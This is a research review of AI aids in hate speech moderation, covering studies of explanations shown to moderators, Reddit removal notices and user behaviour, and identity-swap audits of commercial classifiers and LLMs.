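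The saving of 1.34 seconds is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a platform could have expected from a model at the time. Explanations without errors might have saved more, since the researchers deliberately made some wrong and moderators complained about the errors they noticed.

Models have since improved. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025), Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached 70% on PLEAD. On a new test that combined targets and insults in unfamiliar ways, it scored only 23%, or 45% after training on extra artificial posts. The test posts were also artificial and some contained mistakes, so even a perfect model could not have scored 100%. But the extra training also made the model mark more spans in general and wrongly class more posts as hateful when they quoted a hateful phrase to reject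 it. Larger models may well do better.

### Accuracy when the explanation was wrong

In each setting, 80% of the posts were hateful, and any explanation came from the dataset. Another 10% were hateful, but any explanation was wrong. The last 10% broke no rule, so any explanation of why they broke one was wrong.

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the posts with wrong explanations. When they saw only the post, individual moderators agreed with the dataset's labels between 73% and 92% of the time. Calabrese and colleagues caution that the study measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, whereas a platform would normally treat its moderators' verdicts as correct.

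The hateful posts with wrong explanations are a weak test. In one, the author calls people in Muslim countries terrorists and mentions a "trans boyfriend". The altered explanation named the boyfriend as the target. A moderator who believed it would still have correctly judged the post hateful.

The harmless posts are a better test. One reads "Women like me are scum? Shut up". In PLEAD, "Shut up" is marked as the writer's rejection of the insult. The researchers deleted that mark and left "Women" as the target and "are scum" as a dehumanising comparison. An explainer could make the same mistake about the post from the bus. The 25 moderators made 2,000 judgements on harmless posts in each setting, so a large drop in accuracy would have been easy to detect.

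This is encouraging after the GPT-3 experiment, in which explanations misled crowdworkers. But the Snapchat moderators had experience and saw short marks instead of a paragraph justifying a verdict, and either difference could have protected them from being misled. Showing moderators persuasive paragraphs, or showing crowdworkers wrong marks, would help separate the effect of experience from the effect of format.

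The moderators in this experiment only had to give a verdict. If a platform also requires them to write down a reason, explanations that speed up review could weaken what they write. In the experiment on reporting illegal posts, Sekwenz and colleagues found that a single suggestion with a reason did not improve the justifications people wrote, and could make them worse than those written without assistance.

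### Intent and group tags

Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) report a larger study with model-generated tags in *Hate Explained*. They call their 100 participants moderators, but recruited them through Clickworker, a crowdwork website. GPT-4o tagged a set of training posts, and a smaller model learned from these to tag new posts. Intent tags marked words that expressed a threat, derogation, animosity or another hateful purpose. Group tags marked mentions of groups, whether neutral or insulting.

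Each participant judged about 63 posts from a dataset that includes both veiled and open hate speech. Five senior moderators chose the posts, keeping only those on which at least four of them agreed. For comparison, some settings had random highlights or random probabilities.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Helpfulness of highlights (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 67% | 27.0 | |
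| Classifier's probability | 71% | 31.8 | |
| Random probability | 67% | 33.7 | |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group highlights | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent highlights | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |

Intent tags raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over the post alone. Random highlights did not help, so the gain must come from what the tags marked rather than from colour on the screen. People with intent tags also beat the classifier, which was right 70% of the time, by nine percentage points. The paper reports this lead as 12.9%, which is a relative figure.

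An intent tag may work partly as a verdict, because the tags name hateful purposes and a post tagged "threat" looks hateful before anyone has read it. Carvallo and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for posts with wrong tags, so it is unclear how often the tags misled people.

Unlike the explanations in the Snapchat study, intent tags slowed people down. Participants took about six seconds (23%) longer with them than with the post alone. This may be partly because the study's software asked people to rate the highlights or probabilities they saw, and with the post alone there was nothing to rate. Participants were five seconds faster with intent tags than with random highlights, which suggests that useful marks take less time to deal with than useless ones.

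The difference in accuracy is easier to understand. Snapchat's moderators already knew how to apply a hate speech policy, so they had much less to learn from a tag than the crowdworkers did. The posts were also different, and a hint can help more when hate speech is veiled.

### Highlighted keywords in a live queue at Google

The closest test of model-written aids in ordinary moderation work comes from Google. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in a queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies. PaLM 2, an LLM, classified each post and listed keywords that explained the classification, and the software highlighted those keywords for the human reviewers. The researchers compared two weeks of this with the same reviewers' work from the previous two weeks, using more than 500 posts from each period.

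Google's reviewers improved their precision by 11 percentage points and their recall by nine, and the time they took did not change significantly. At Snapchat, by contrast, explanations saved time but left accuracy unchanged. Google's reviewers had many more policies to consider, and a highlight may have helped them notice a passage they would have missed.

Unlike the Snapchat experiment, the pilot took place in real working conditions, but its design was weaker. Reviewers volunteered for the feature, and no comparison group worked without it during the same two weeks. A change in the mix of posts could therefore explain part of the improvement. Thomas and colleagues also warn that this kind of assistance may bias reviewers towards agreeing with the model.

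The pilot also raises doubt about how far the Snapchat result applies elsewhere. In the Snapchat experiment, 90% of the posts broke the rules, whereas reviewers of Google's queue found that roughly 90% of user reports were mistaken. Marked spans can help a moderator confirm a violation quickly. But if a platform marked spans in every post in a queue like Google's, the marks in about nine in ten posts would point to a violation that was not there. Moderators might take longer to dismiss those reports, or stop looking at the marks.

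### Agreement and trust in two smaller studies

Some studies of explanations measure something other than whether people decide correctly. *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues, 2023) tested a moderation dashboard that highlighted the words influencing a classifier, showed the classifier's confidence and listed similar posts. Forty volunteers without moderation expertise, 34 of them students, judged posts in English or German after seeing a suggested label.

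One group saw labels from a person, another saw labels from a model, a third saw the model's labels after a person had revised them, and the fourth used the dashboard. Agreement with the suggested label was highest in the dashboard group for German and in the revised-label group for English, at 76% in both cases.

Geleta and colleagues treat the German result as a sign that explanations improve moderators' decisions. However, agreeing with a label is only good if the label is right, and the German classifier was correct on just 68% of test posts. If it was equally accurate on the posts in the study, people who agreed 76% of the time must have accepted some wrong labels. The groups were also tiny, since forty people were divided among four groups and two languages, leaving about five per group in each language.

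The second study, a master's thesis titled *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), used explanations by an LLM. Eight people rated 100 hate speech verdicts in four versions. One version had only the label from a BERT classifier, and the other three also had explanations by a GPT model. Participants rated all three kinds of explanation as more trustworthy than the label alone. When the label was wrong, their trust was still 96% to 98% as high as when it was right.

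Eight people is too small a sample to conclude much about moderators, but the result fits other evidence that a fluent explanation can make a mistake harder to notice. Aziz also concluded that people cannot recognise faithful explanations, but this is less well supported. He defined faithfulness by comparing explanations with the words that human annotators had marked in HateXplain. Those marks show why people consider a post hateful, not what influenced the classifier.

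### Effects on moderators' discomfort

Reading hate speech all day can harm moderators, and an explanation might reduce or increase the strain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, studied this with 283 crowdworkers, about half of them Asian. Participants judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people, half of them wrongly. Some saw the words that had most influenced the classifier, as identified by LIME. Others saw a slightly edited version that the classifier would not have flagged.

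Participants rated six negative feelings before and after the task. Their total discomfort rose by 3.4 points without explanations and by 1.7 with highlighted words. The researchers suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, reviewers could miss that the author is quoting someone else.

People who saw the edited tweets agreed slightly more with stereotypes about Asian people afterwards than people who saw no explanation. The edited tweets also affected Asian and non-Asian participants differently on two of the study's five measures. An explanation can therefore be unfair to reviewers as well as to the people who write the posts.

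A platform could also soften the hateful words. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 80 people in a simulated moderation task, some of whom saw softened language. The softening did not reduce accuracy and slightly raised the share of violations caught, but the benefits people perceived did not match the measured effect on their well-being.

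## Removal notices on Reddit and what users do when told why

Explanations that help moderators may never reach the people who wrote the posts. According to *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), Reddit does not automatically tell users when a moderator removes their submission, and most communities don't tell them either. Moderators can give a reason by commenting on the post, attaching a short tag to it or sending a private message, or they can set up a bot to do this. Most research on how users respond to reasons comes from Reddit, because practice varies so much there and many of the comments are public.

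Other platforms send notices that give very little information. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) described TikTok's notice as "This content was removed because of a Community Guidelines violation", with a button to appeal. Interviewees widely agreed that a lack of transparency erodes users' trust, though "trust" can mean several things.

### Four outcomes often called trust

Suppose a platform removes the post about the bus and sends its author a reason. Researchers could measure her response in four ways.

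| Outcome | How to measure it | What it might mean for her |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the decision | Ask whether the removal was right | She agrees that her post broke a rule |
| Feeling fairly treated | Ask whether the process was fair | She disagrees, but thinks the platform treats everyone this way |
| Changing behaviour | Count later violations | She stops quoting abuse that she hears |
| Staying on the platform | Count later posts | She keeps posting |

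She could feel fairly treated and still leave, or stay and still believe the platform was wrong. The third outcome is hard to interpret because her post was harmless. If she stops reporting abuse, fewer of her posts will be removed, and a study that treats moderators' decisions as correct will count this as an improvement.

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal. 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason for it and 29% expressed some frustration. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again, as were users who had read the community's guidelines. People who read rules before posting may be more inclined to accept them, so the survey can't show that the explanations caused the difference.

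In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) report an online experiment on removal explanations that further divides the second outcome into perceived fairness and perceived justice.

### Later posts and later removals

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) is the main study of what users do, as opposed to what they say. It used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Using software that groups texts by their vocabulary, the researchers found that explanations often taught users the community's norms. They then used regression models to link explanations to what users did next.

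Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that users who received an explanation had lower odds of another removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. This supports automating explanations, since a bot can explain every removal at almost no cost.

Users who received explanations also posted less afterwards, as Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) note in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*. This seems inconsistent with the survey, in which users who received explanations were more willing to post again. People may not do what they say, or they may return but post less often. In either case, a platform that wants both fewer violations and more activity may have to choose between them.

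Posting less can also make users' behaviour look better than it is. If moderators remove one in five of a user's posts, the chance of at least one removal is 89% over ten posts (1 − 0.8¹⁰) but 67% over five, even though the posts are no better. To show that users have learned something, researchers need to measure removals per post as well as per user.

### Why explained users might have done better anyway

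Communities that explain their removals may also have clearer rules, more moderators or more cooperative members. Suppose explanations have no effect, and two communities each make 1,000 removals, all affecting different users. Community A explains 80% of its removals, and 20% of its affected users break a rule again. Community B explains 10%, and 40% of its affected users break a rule again.

| | Explained | Broke a rule again | Not explained | Broke a rule again |
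|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 800 | 160 | 200 | 40 |
| Community B | 100 | 40 | 900 | 360 |
| Total | 900 | 200 (22%) | 1,100 | 400 (36%) |

In the combined figures, explained users seem much better behaved, although within each community there is no difference.

Regression models can adjust for differences like these, but only if researchers have measured them. A model can include a community's size, for example, but not a moderator's hunch about how a particular user will react. Moderators do act on such hunches. In the MetaFilter discussion *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), a moderator who ran two large Reddit communities said they had become much more selective about explaining removals, partly because some users replied with abuse or disputed every decision. Another commenter asked whether explanations change behaviour or moderators learn to give them when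 they expect a good response. The 2019 study's design can't distinguish between these possibilities, so its statement that explanations reduce the odds of future removals is too strong.

Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, partly separated the effect of removing a comment from the effect of its author regretting it. They studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Moderators there sometimes take a while to remove a comment, and its author may keep posting in the meantime. If the author's behaviour improves only after the removal, the removal is a more likely cause than regret. Removal did reduce rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but the researchers found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways. They didn't test the effect of explanations, though the same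 method could work for explanations that arrive late.

More recent work is consistent with the 2019 study but has similar limits. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes research by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu on about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts in 40 Reddit communities. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and received more upvotes, and the association was stronger when they had been given an explanation or guidelines.

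The strongest evidence that explaining rules changes behaviour comes from an experiment in which users saw the explanation before they posted. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) tested a Reddit feature that warns users about rules while they write. AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based bot, removed 34.9% fewer posts from users with the feature than from those without it. Users with the feature also started 5.7% fewer posts.

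However, among people who submitted a post, those with the feature were 17.7% more likely to have a moderator remove it. The researchers suspect that some users reworded their posts just enough to get past AutoModerator. A notice that names the exact phrase behind a hate speech flag could have the same drawback, because it would help people who want to evade the classifier as well as those who want to follow the rules.

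### People who see someone else's notice

One public notice can reach many readers besides the person it addresses. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha studied these bystanders on r/AskReddit and r/science. They identified 636 removal explanations from June 2022 and defined a bystander as anyone other than the removed post's author who had commented in the same discussion. They then grouped bystanders with other users who had similar histories, including how often they posted, how many of their submissions moderators had removed and which words they used. The final comparison covered 9,732 bystanders and about 323,000 other users.

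| Change relative to similar users | r/AskReddit | r/science |
|---|---|---|
| Posting frequency | +0.453 | +0.025 |
| Comments as a share of all posts | +0.193 | +0.216 |
| Share of submissions removed | 0.000 | +0.001 |

The first two changes were statistically significant in both communities, and the third was significant in neither. Bystanders became more active, but moderators kept removing the same share of their submissions. The researchers suggest that explanations show people that a community is well moderated and give them confidence to take part.

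A simpler possibility is that bystanders posted more afterwards just because they were still active. By definition, they had commented in a discussion during June. The researchers gave each comparison user a random date from the same period, but that user might have left the community weeks earlier. Comparing bystanders with people who commented in June on similar discussions that had no removal notice would help rule this out.

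Shan and Qiu reported that users' own posts improved more when they also saw other people's posts removed. The difference may be due to how the studies measured quality, since upvotes can rise even if the removal rate stays the same. Or onlookers may learn mainly when they have had a post removed themselves.

### Notices from bots and notices from people

Jhaver, Rathi and Saha also planned to compare bots with human moderators. They couldn't, because bots wrote every explanation on r/AskReddit and people wrote every one on r/science, so any difference could have come from the communities.

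In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) had far more data, with 11.8 million moderation notices sent to 9.3 million Reddit users from 2021 to 2025. They classified senders by username, counting names containing "bot" or "auto" as bots, names containing "modteam" as shared team accounts, and the rest as people. Bots sent 86% of the notices.

The researchers scored how likely it was that each user had withdrawn from posting:

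withdrawal = 1 / (1 + exp(1.443(*x* + 1.846))), where *x* = ln(posts after / (posts before + 1)).

The added 1 stands for the removed post. Someone who keeps posting at the same rate scores 0.065, and someone whose posting falls by 84% scores 0.5. A second score, resistance, rises steeply when a user receives many further moderator actions relative to the number of posts. The third combines them:

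compliance = (1 − withdrawal) × (1 − resistance).

A user can therefore score highly on compliance without changing anything, as long as they keep posting and moderators rarely act against them again.

Withdrawal was 0.072 higher and compliance 0.045 lower after notices from people than after notices from bots. After notices from team accounts, withdrawal was 0.085 higher and compliance 0.078 lower than after notices from bots. Differences in resistance were negligible. Zhou and colleagues think that a bot's notice feels less like a personal judgement, and that a team account gives users no one in particular to appeal to.

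But bots and people dealt with different problems. More than half of the bots' notices concerned account issues, such as an account that was too new. Harmful or illegal content accounted for 0.5% of bots' notices, compared with 3.8% for people and 7% for team accounts. The advantage of bots appeared in every category and was largest for harmful or illegal content, so the mix of categories can't fully explain it. Within a category, though, bots may get the obvious cases and people the disputed ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes. Since every case included a notice, the study also could not test whether a notice is better than no notice.

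Users also tended to show more resistance when notices were longer and more elaborate, and this association was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account issues. They tended to show less resistance overall when notices used cause-and-effect language. This might favour a short notice that states one clear reason. However, moderators may write longer notices when they expect an argument, and most users' resistance scores were close to zero.

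Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes an experiment in which nearly 400 people thought they were trying out a new social media site. Over two days, they saw a harassing comment that other users, an AI or an unnamed source had moderated. The harassment was either clear or ambiguous, which made six conditions of about 65 people each. Participants were more likely to question the AI's decision and its accountability, but only when the comment was ambiguous.

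That doubt may be useful, because the post about the bus is ambiguous to a classifier, and people should be most willing to question flags on posts like it. However, the participants were onlookers, and someone whose own post was removed may react differently.

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, found that people trusted AI moderation as much as human moderation overall, but that their trust depended on which mental shortcut the mention of AI triggered. One person might think of machines as impartial, and another as unable to understand a joke. In a related study, described in Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, people with less trust in other humans had more trust in AI moderation. People can therefore react in opposite ways to the same notice even when average trust in AI and human moderation is equal.

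Molina and Sundar also found that people trusted the system more when they could give it feedback, because this gave them a greater sense of control. A platform could add a feedback button without making its decisions more accurate, so this trust is not evidence that the moderation is good.

### What generated notices could change

In 2023, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha suggested that LLMs could write removal notices for platforms that lack the resources to write their own, and called for a comparison with notices written by people. That comparison still seems to be missing. The evidence on how users respond comes from notices that people wrote or that bots filled in from templates. Some of the bots in Zhou and colleagues' data may have used LLMs, but one can't tell from a username.

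Generated notices might work better than templates because they can refer to the post itself. Over a third of the surveyed Reddit users did not know why their post had been removed. Zhou and colleagues also cite Gonçalves and colleagues (2023), who found that pointing people to generic guidelines made moderation seem less fair and that transparent explanations improved trust.

A specific notice can also be wrong in more ways than a template, which can cite the wrong rule but doesn't describe what the user meant. An LLM might generate a notice to the woman on the bus that reads, "You compared Muslims to vermin." She could find this far more insulting than a generic notice. It could also help her, because she would see the mistake and could reply that she was quoting someone. Or it could persuade her that she had broken a rule, as GPT-3's explanations swayed some readers, and she might not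 appeal.

A platform could test the effect of generated notices by randomly assigning users to receive either a template or a generated notice. EU law requires platforms to give a reason, so the test could include a group with no explanation only outside the EU. Reviewers who had not seen the notices would need to check whether a sample of the removals was correct, including some that nobody appealed. If generated notices reduced appeals only for correct removals, they would be helping users understand the rules. If appeals fell just as much for mistaken removals, the platform would have less work, but more harmless posts would stay down.

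## Audits that change only the group named in a sentence

Explanations don't change a classifier's error rates, so a test of the fairness claim has to start with which posts the classifier flags. Researchers can compare error rates on real posts about different groups, or they can run an identity swap, which changes only the group named in a sentence and checks whether the verdict changes.

### Racial bias in classifiers from 2019

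Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. They then ran all five on tweets by two groups of Americans, one whose language resembled that of Black neighbourhoods and one whose language resembled that of white neighbourhoods. The classifiers had eleven negative labels between them, such as "hate", "harassment" and "spam", and applied nine of these significantly more often to the Black-aligned tweets. One classifier called 4.9% of those tweets hate speech, compared with 1.9% of the white-aligned ones. Another had rates of 11.1% and 6.1%.

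The test tweets had no labels, so these are flag rates, not error rates. Part of the gap could be because some common swear words appeared more often in the Black-aligned tweets. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same word, the gap usually narrowed but did not disappear.

Classifiers can be biased by whom a post mentions, as well as by how it is written. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2018 test of Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Perspective gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" because its training data included many comments that used "gay" as an insult.

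These findings did not make fairness tests routine. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, though studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report one. Only 17 of the 56 fully addressed implicit hate speech, which relies on stereotypes, sarcasm or coded language instead of slurs.

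### Five commercial services in 2024

Many websites buy their first-stage classifier from a large technology company. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using texts from four datasets: HateXplain, SBIC, Civil Comments (longer online comments) and ToxiGen (partly machine-written statements, most of them implicit).

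The table shows the error rates on HateXplain, where the hate is mostly explicit, and SBIC, where much of it is implied.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | SBIC: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
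| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. On SBIC, OpenAI's service and Perspective missed more than half of the hateful ones. As with other results on HateXplain, the rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. Most services were better at ranking hateful posts above harmless ones than at setting the threshold for flagging a post, so a customer could avoid some of these errors by adjusting the threshold.

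Hartmann and colleagues also compared results for eight groups. The services tended to over-flag posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, and to miss hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latino people. They also missed much of the implicit hate against LGBTQ people. On a version of ToxiGen in which half the statements were about LGBTQ people, Microsoft's service scored an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

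Google's service produced the most extreme result, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the statements were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Comparisons like these can mislead. If the posts about one group include more borderline cases, a classifier will make more mistakes about that group even if the group's name doesn't affect its scores. To rule this out, the researchers used nearly 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the group named. One sentence in each pair used a term for a minority, such as "gay", and the other used its majority counterpart, such as "straight". The researchers then subtracted the minority version's score from the majority version's.

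For "gay", the average difference was −0.24. At that average, a sentence that scores 0.30 about a straight person would score 0.54 about a gay person, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. Most minority terms raised scores, though only slightly for some groups, and terms for Latino people often lowered them. The swaps changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones, which were already high. Amazon's service showed the strongest bias, against Muslim and Jewish people, and OpenAI's showed the weakest overall.

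One likely cause is the training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the neutral minority terms had the label "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data can do well by treating the term itself as evidence of hate speech.

### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

The post about the bus is counter-speech, which challenges hate speech and often repeats its words. Classifiers also struggle with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without contempt. To find out how often such posts caused errors, two of the researchers read 928 wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 missed ones, with the words that most affected each score marked.

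Counter-speech made up between 6% and 9% of each service's wrong flags. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% for OpenAI, 6% for Amazon and 4% for Microsoft, but none for Google or Perspective. These are shares of the mistakes, so a customer can't use them to work out how likely a service is to flag a given piece of counter-speech. If a service wrongly flags nearly everything, any one kind of speech will be a small share of its wrong flags.

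More of the wrong flags were on texts that only mentioned a group. Neutral sentences with a group's name accounted for 27% of Microsoft's wrong flags, and plain description accounted for 35% of Google's. Small differences between services mean little, because the categories overlap and the two researchers' agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when they coded the same wrong flags separately.

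### Which of the services still run

Two of the five are closing. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, and customers will get no direct help moving to another service. Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on 15 March 2027 and has replaced it with Azure AI Content Safety.

Amazon stopped offering three Comprehend features to new customers in April 2026. Toxicity detection and the rest of the service are unchanged, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*. Google Cloud still documents its moderation method in *Moderate text*.

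A service that still runs may no longer use the model that Hartmann and colleagues tested. They criticised Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI for not disclosing which model each service used or when that model was updated. Without that information, customers have to repeat the audit to find out whether the 2024 results still apply.

### Seven versions of every sentence

Platforms that replace these services with an LLM need the same test. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) applied a stricter identity swap to four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The sentences came from HateCheck, a set of purpose-written test cases that also appeared in HateDecide.

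HateCheck has 3,728 short English sentences, divided into 29 kinds. Some kinds are hateful, such as expressions of disgust, threats, and insults with altered spelling. Others only resemble hate speech, such as sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, or abuse aimed at someone for reasons unrelated to a protected group. Developers can see which kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong, which they couldn't learn from a single accuracy figure.

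Many of the sentences come from templates such as "I have so much disdain for these [group]". Wang and Song used the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven of its groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Each template has the same correct label whichever group is named, "hateful" for 325 templates and "not hateful" for the other 96.

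The researchers then calculated each group's excess error. Let *e*(*t*, *g*) be 1 if the model gets template *t* wrong for group *g*, and 0 if it gets it right. With |*T*| templates, the excess error of group *g* is

Δ(*g*) = (1 / |*T*|) Σₜ [ *e*(*t*, *g*) − (1/6) Σₕ *e*(*t*, *h*) ],

where *h* runs over the other six groups. For each template, the formula takes the error for one group and subtracts the share of the other six groups with an error. It then averages the results. Here is an invented example with four hateful templates.

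| Template | Women | Other groups missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Missed (1) | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |
| B | Missed (1) | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| C | Caught (0) | 1 of 6 | −0.17 |
| D | Caught (0) | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

The differences add up to 1.33, and dividing by four gives 0.33, so the model's miss rate was 33 percentage points higher for women. It missed half of the statements about women and a sixth of the same statements about the other groups. Template B adds less to the total than template A because the model missed that sentence for several groups.

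### Hateful statements about women

All four models scored above 0.95 on HateCheck as a whole in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to hateful and harmless sentences. But two of them missed hateful statements about women far more often than the same statements about other groups.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
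| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

Accuracy scores do not reveal this gap. DeepSeek had the highest accuracy and the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap. Women are one of seven groups, so a miss rate 8.3 points higher for them adds only about 1.2 points to the overall miss rate on the shared templates. Sending uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer would not close the gap, because the models were about as confident in their mistakes about women as in those about other groups.

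Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women. Nine of these had altered spellings, eight expressed strong dislike, four were profane and three were insulting claims such as "Women are just so sickening". It also missed statements about immigrants 2.9 points more often than average.

Wang and Song's figures show a gap for women but contradict their claim that Hy4 recognised the same sentences as hateful whenever the sentences named any other group. Changing the group changed Hy4's verdict on 34 of the hateful templates (10.5%). On those templates, Hy4 missed 30 sentences about women and 15 about immigrants, so at least 11 templates must have failed for both groups.

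Hartmann and colleagues found almost the opposite for the commercial services, which were generally most accurate on posts about women. They tested different systems, and the posts about women in their datasets may also have been easier to classify than posts about other groups. Wang and Song's templates avoid that second problem by changing only the group named. Researchers had already found the same weakness in older classifiers in 2021, using HateCheck.

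### Reasons for the same sentence, side by side

Wang and Song asked each model to give a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, in that order. They used the reasons to look for differences in the standards the models applied.

Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful. Its explanation was that the sentence expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender" without dehumanising anyone or calling for violence. It classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful, with the explanation that the sentence expressed strong aversion to trans people as a group. Neither sentence contains dehumanising language or a call for violence, but Hy4's explanation cited their absence only for the sentence about women.

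A moderator who read only Hy4's reason for the sentence about women would have little cause to object, because "like you" addresses one person and most policies treat a personal insult differently from an attack on a group. The moderator would have to compare the two reasons to see the double standard.

To make this comparison across all the missed templates, the researchers searched the reasons for two kinds of wording. The first kind denied that the sentence targeted a protected group, or called the sentence personal. The second cited a protected group or characteristic. They counted a contrast when the reason for a missed statement about women used the first kind, and the reason for the same template, correctly classified for at least one other group, used the second.

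| Model | Missed templates compared | Reason for the miss denied a group target or called it personal | Same wording in reasons for correct verdicts | Templates with a contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 30 | 73% | 4% | 22 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 56% | 7% | 9 |
| GLM | 6 | 67% | 6% | 4 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Some of this contrast is unavoidable because the model is justifying a label it has already chosen, so its reasons for "hateful" and "not hateful" would differ even if the labels were random. A fairer baseline is the reasons it gives for missed statements about another group. Hy4 missed 15 statements about immigrants, and 60% of its reasons for those also denied a group target or called the statement personal, which is not far below the 73% for women. Calling a statement personal seems to be one of Hy4's usual justifications for the label "not hateful", and it gave that label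 to more of the statements about women.

The models also applied the stated rule inconsistently. All four labelled "She should be killed" hateful, although HateCheck does not, because the sentence names no protected group. Yet GLM cleared "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a "hyperbolic expression of frustration targeting an individual". If GLM cleared every threat against an individual, it would have cleared both sentences. It may have read the second as a joke, but that would not explain why it labelled the same threat against "that trans person" hateful.

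Swapping the group may also change the meaning of the sentence in other ways. English speakers often say "that woman" just to identify someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. A reader could reasonably find a sentence with the second phrase more hostile towards a group. Hartmann and colleagues point out that every identity swap assumes the new term does not interact with the rest of the sentence in this way. Such interactions could explain some of the missed sentences with "that woman" or "women like you", but hardly "Women are just so sickening".

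### Adding a definition that lists sex

The models may not have known that the test counted women as a protected group, so Wang and Song repeated it with HateCheck's definition in the prompt. That definition lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics.

The gap narrowed a little. Hy4's excess for women went from 8.3 to 6.7 points, DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6 and GLM's from 1.6 to 1.5. The drops for Hy4 and DeepSeek could be due to chance, but a true drop of nearly 4 points is also plausible for each, so the definition may have helped somewhat. The reasons barely changed. In 20 of Hy4's 27 remaining misses and eight of DeepSeek's nine, the explanation still presented the statement as personal. One DeepSeek explanation, for example, was that the sentence showed violent intent towards a woman but did not target her as a member of a protected group.

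Hy4 did worse on statements about immigrants when the prompt included HateCheck's definition of hate speech. HateCheck labels hateful statements about immigrants as hate speech, but its definition mentions only "national or ethnic origin", not immigration status. Hy4 cleared 13 statements about immigrants that it had flagged without the definition, and its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The explanation it generated was that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition".

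This reason has better support than the others in the audit because the researchers tested Hy4 both with and without the definition that the reason cites. Hy4 caught the statements without the definition and missed them with it, so the definition affected the verdicts. Adding "immigration status" to the definition's list would test the reason further. If Hy4 then caught the 13 statements again, its explanation would probably be faithful. The claim that a statement about women is "personal" has not passed a test like this.

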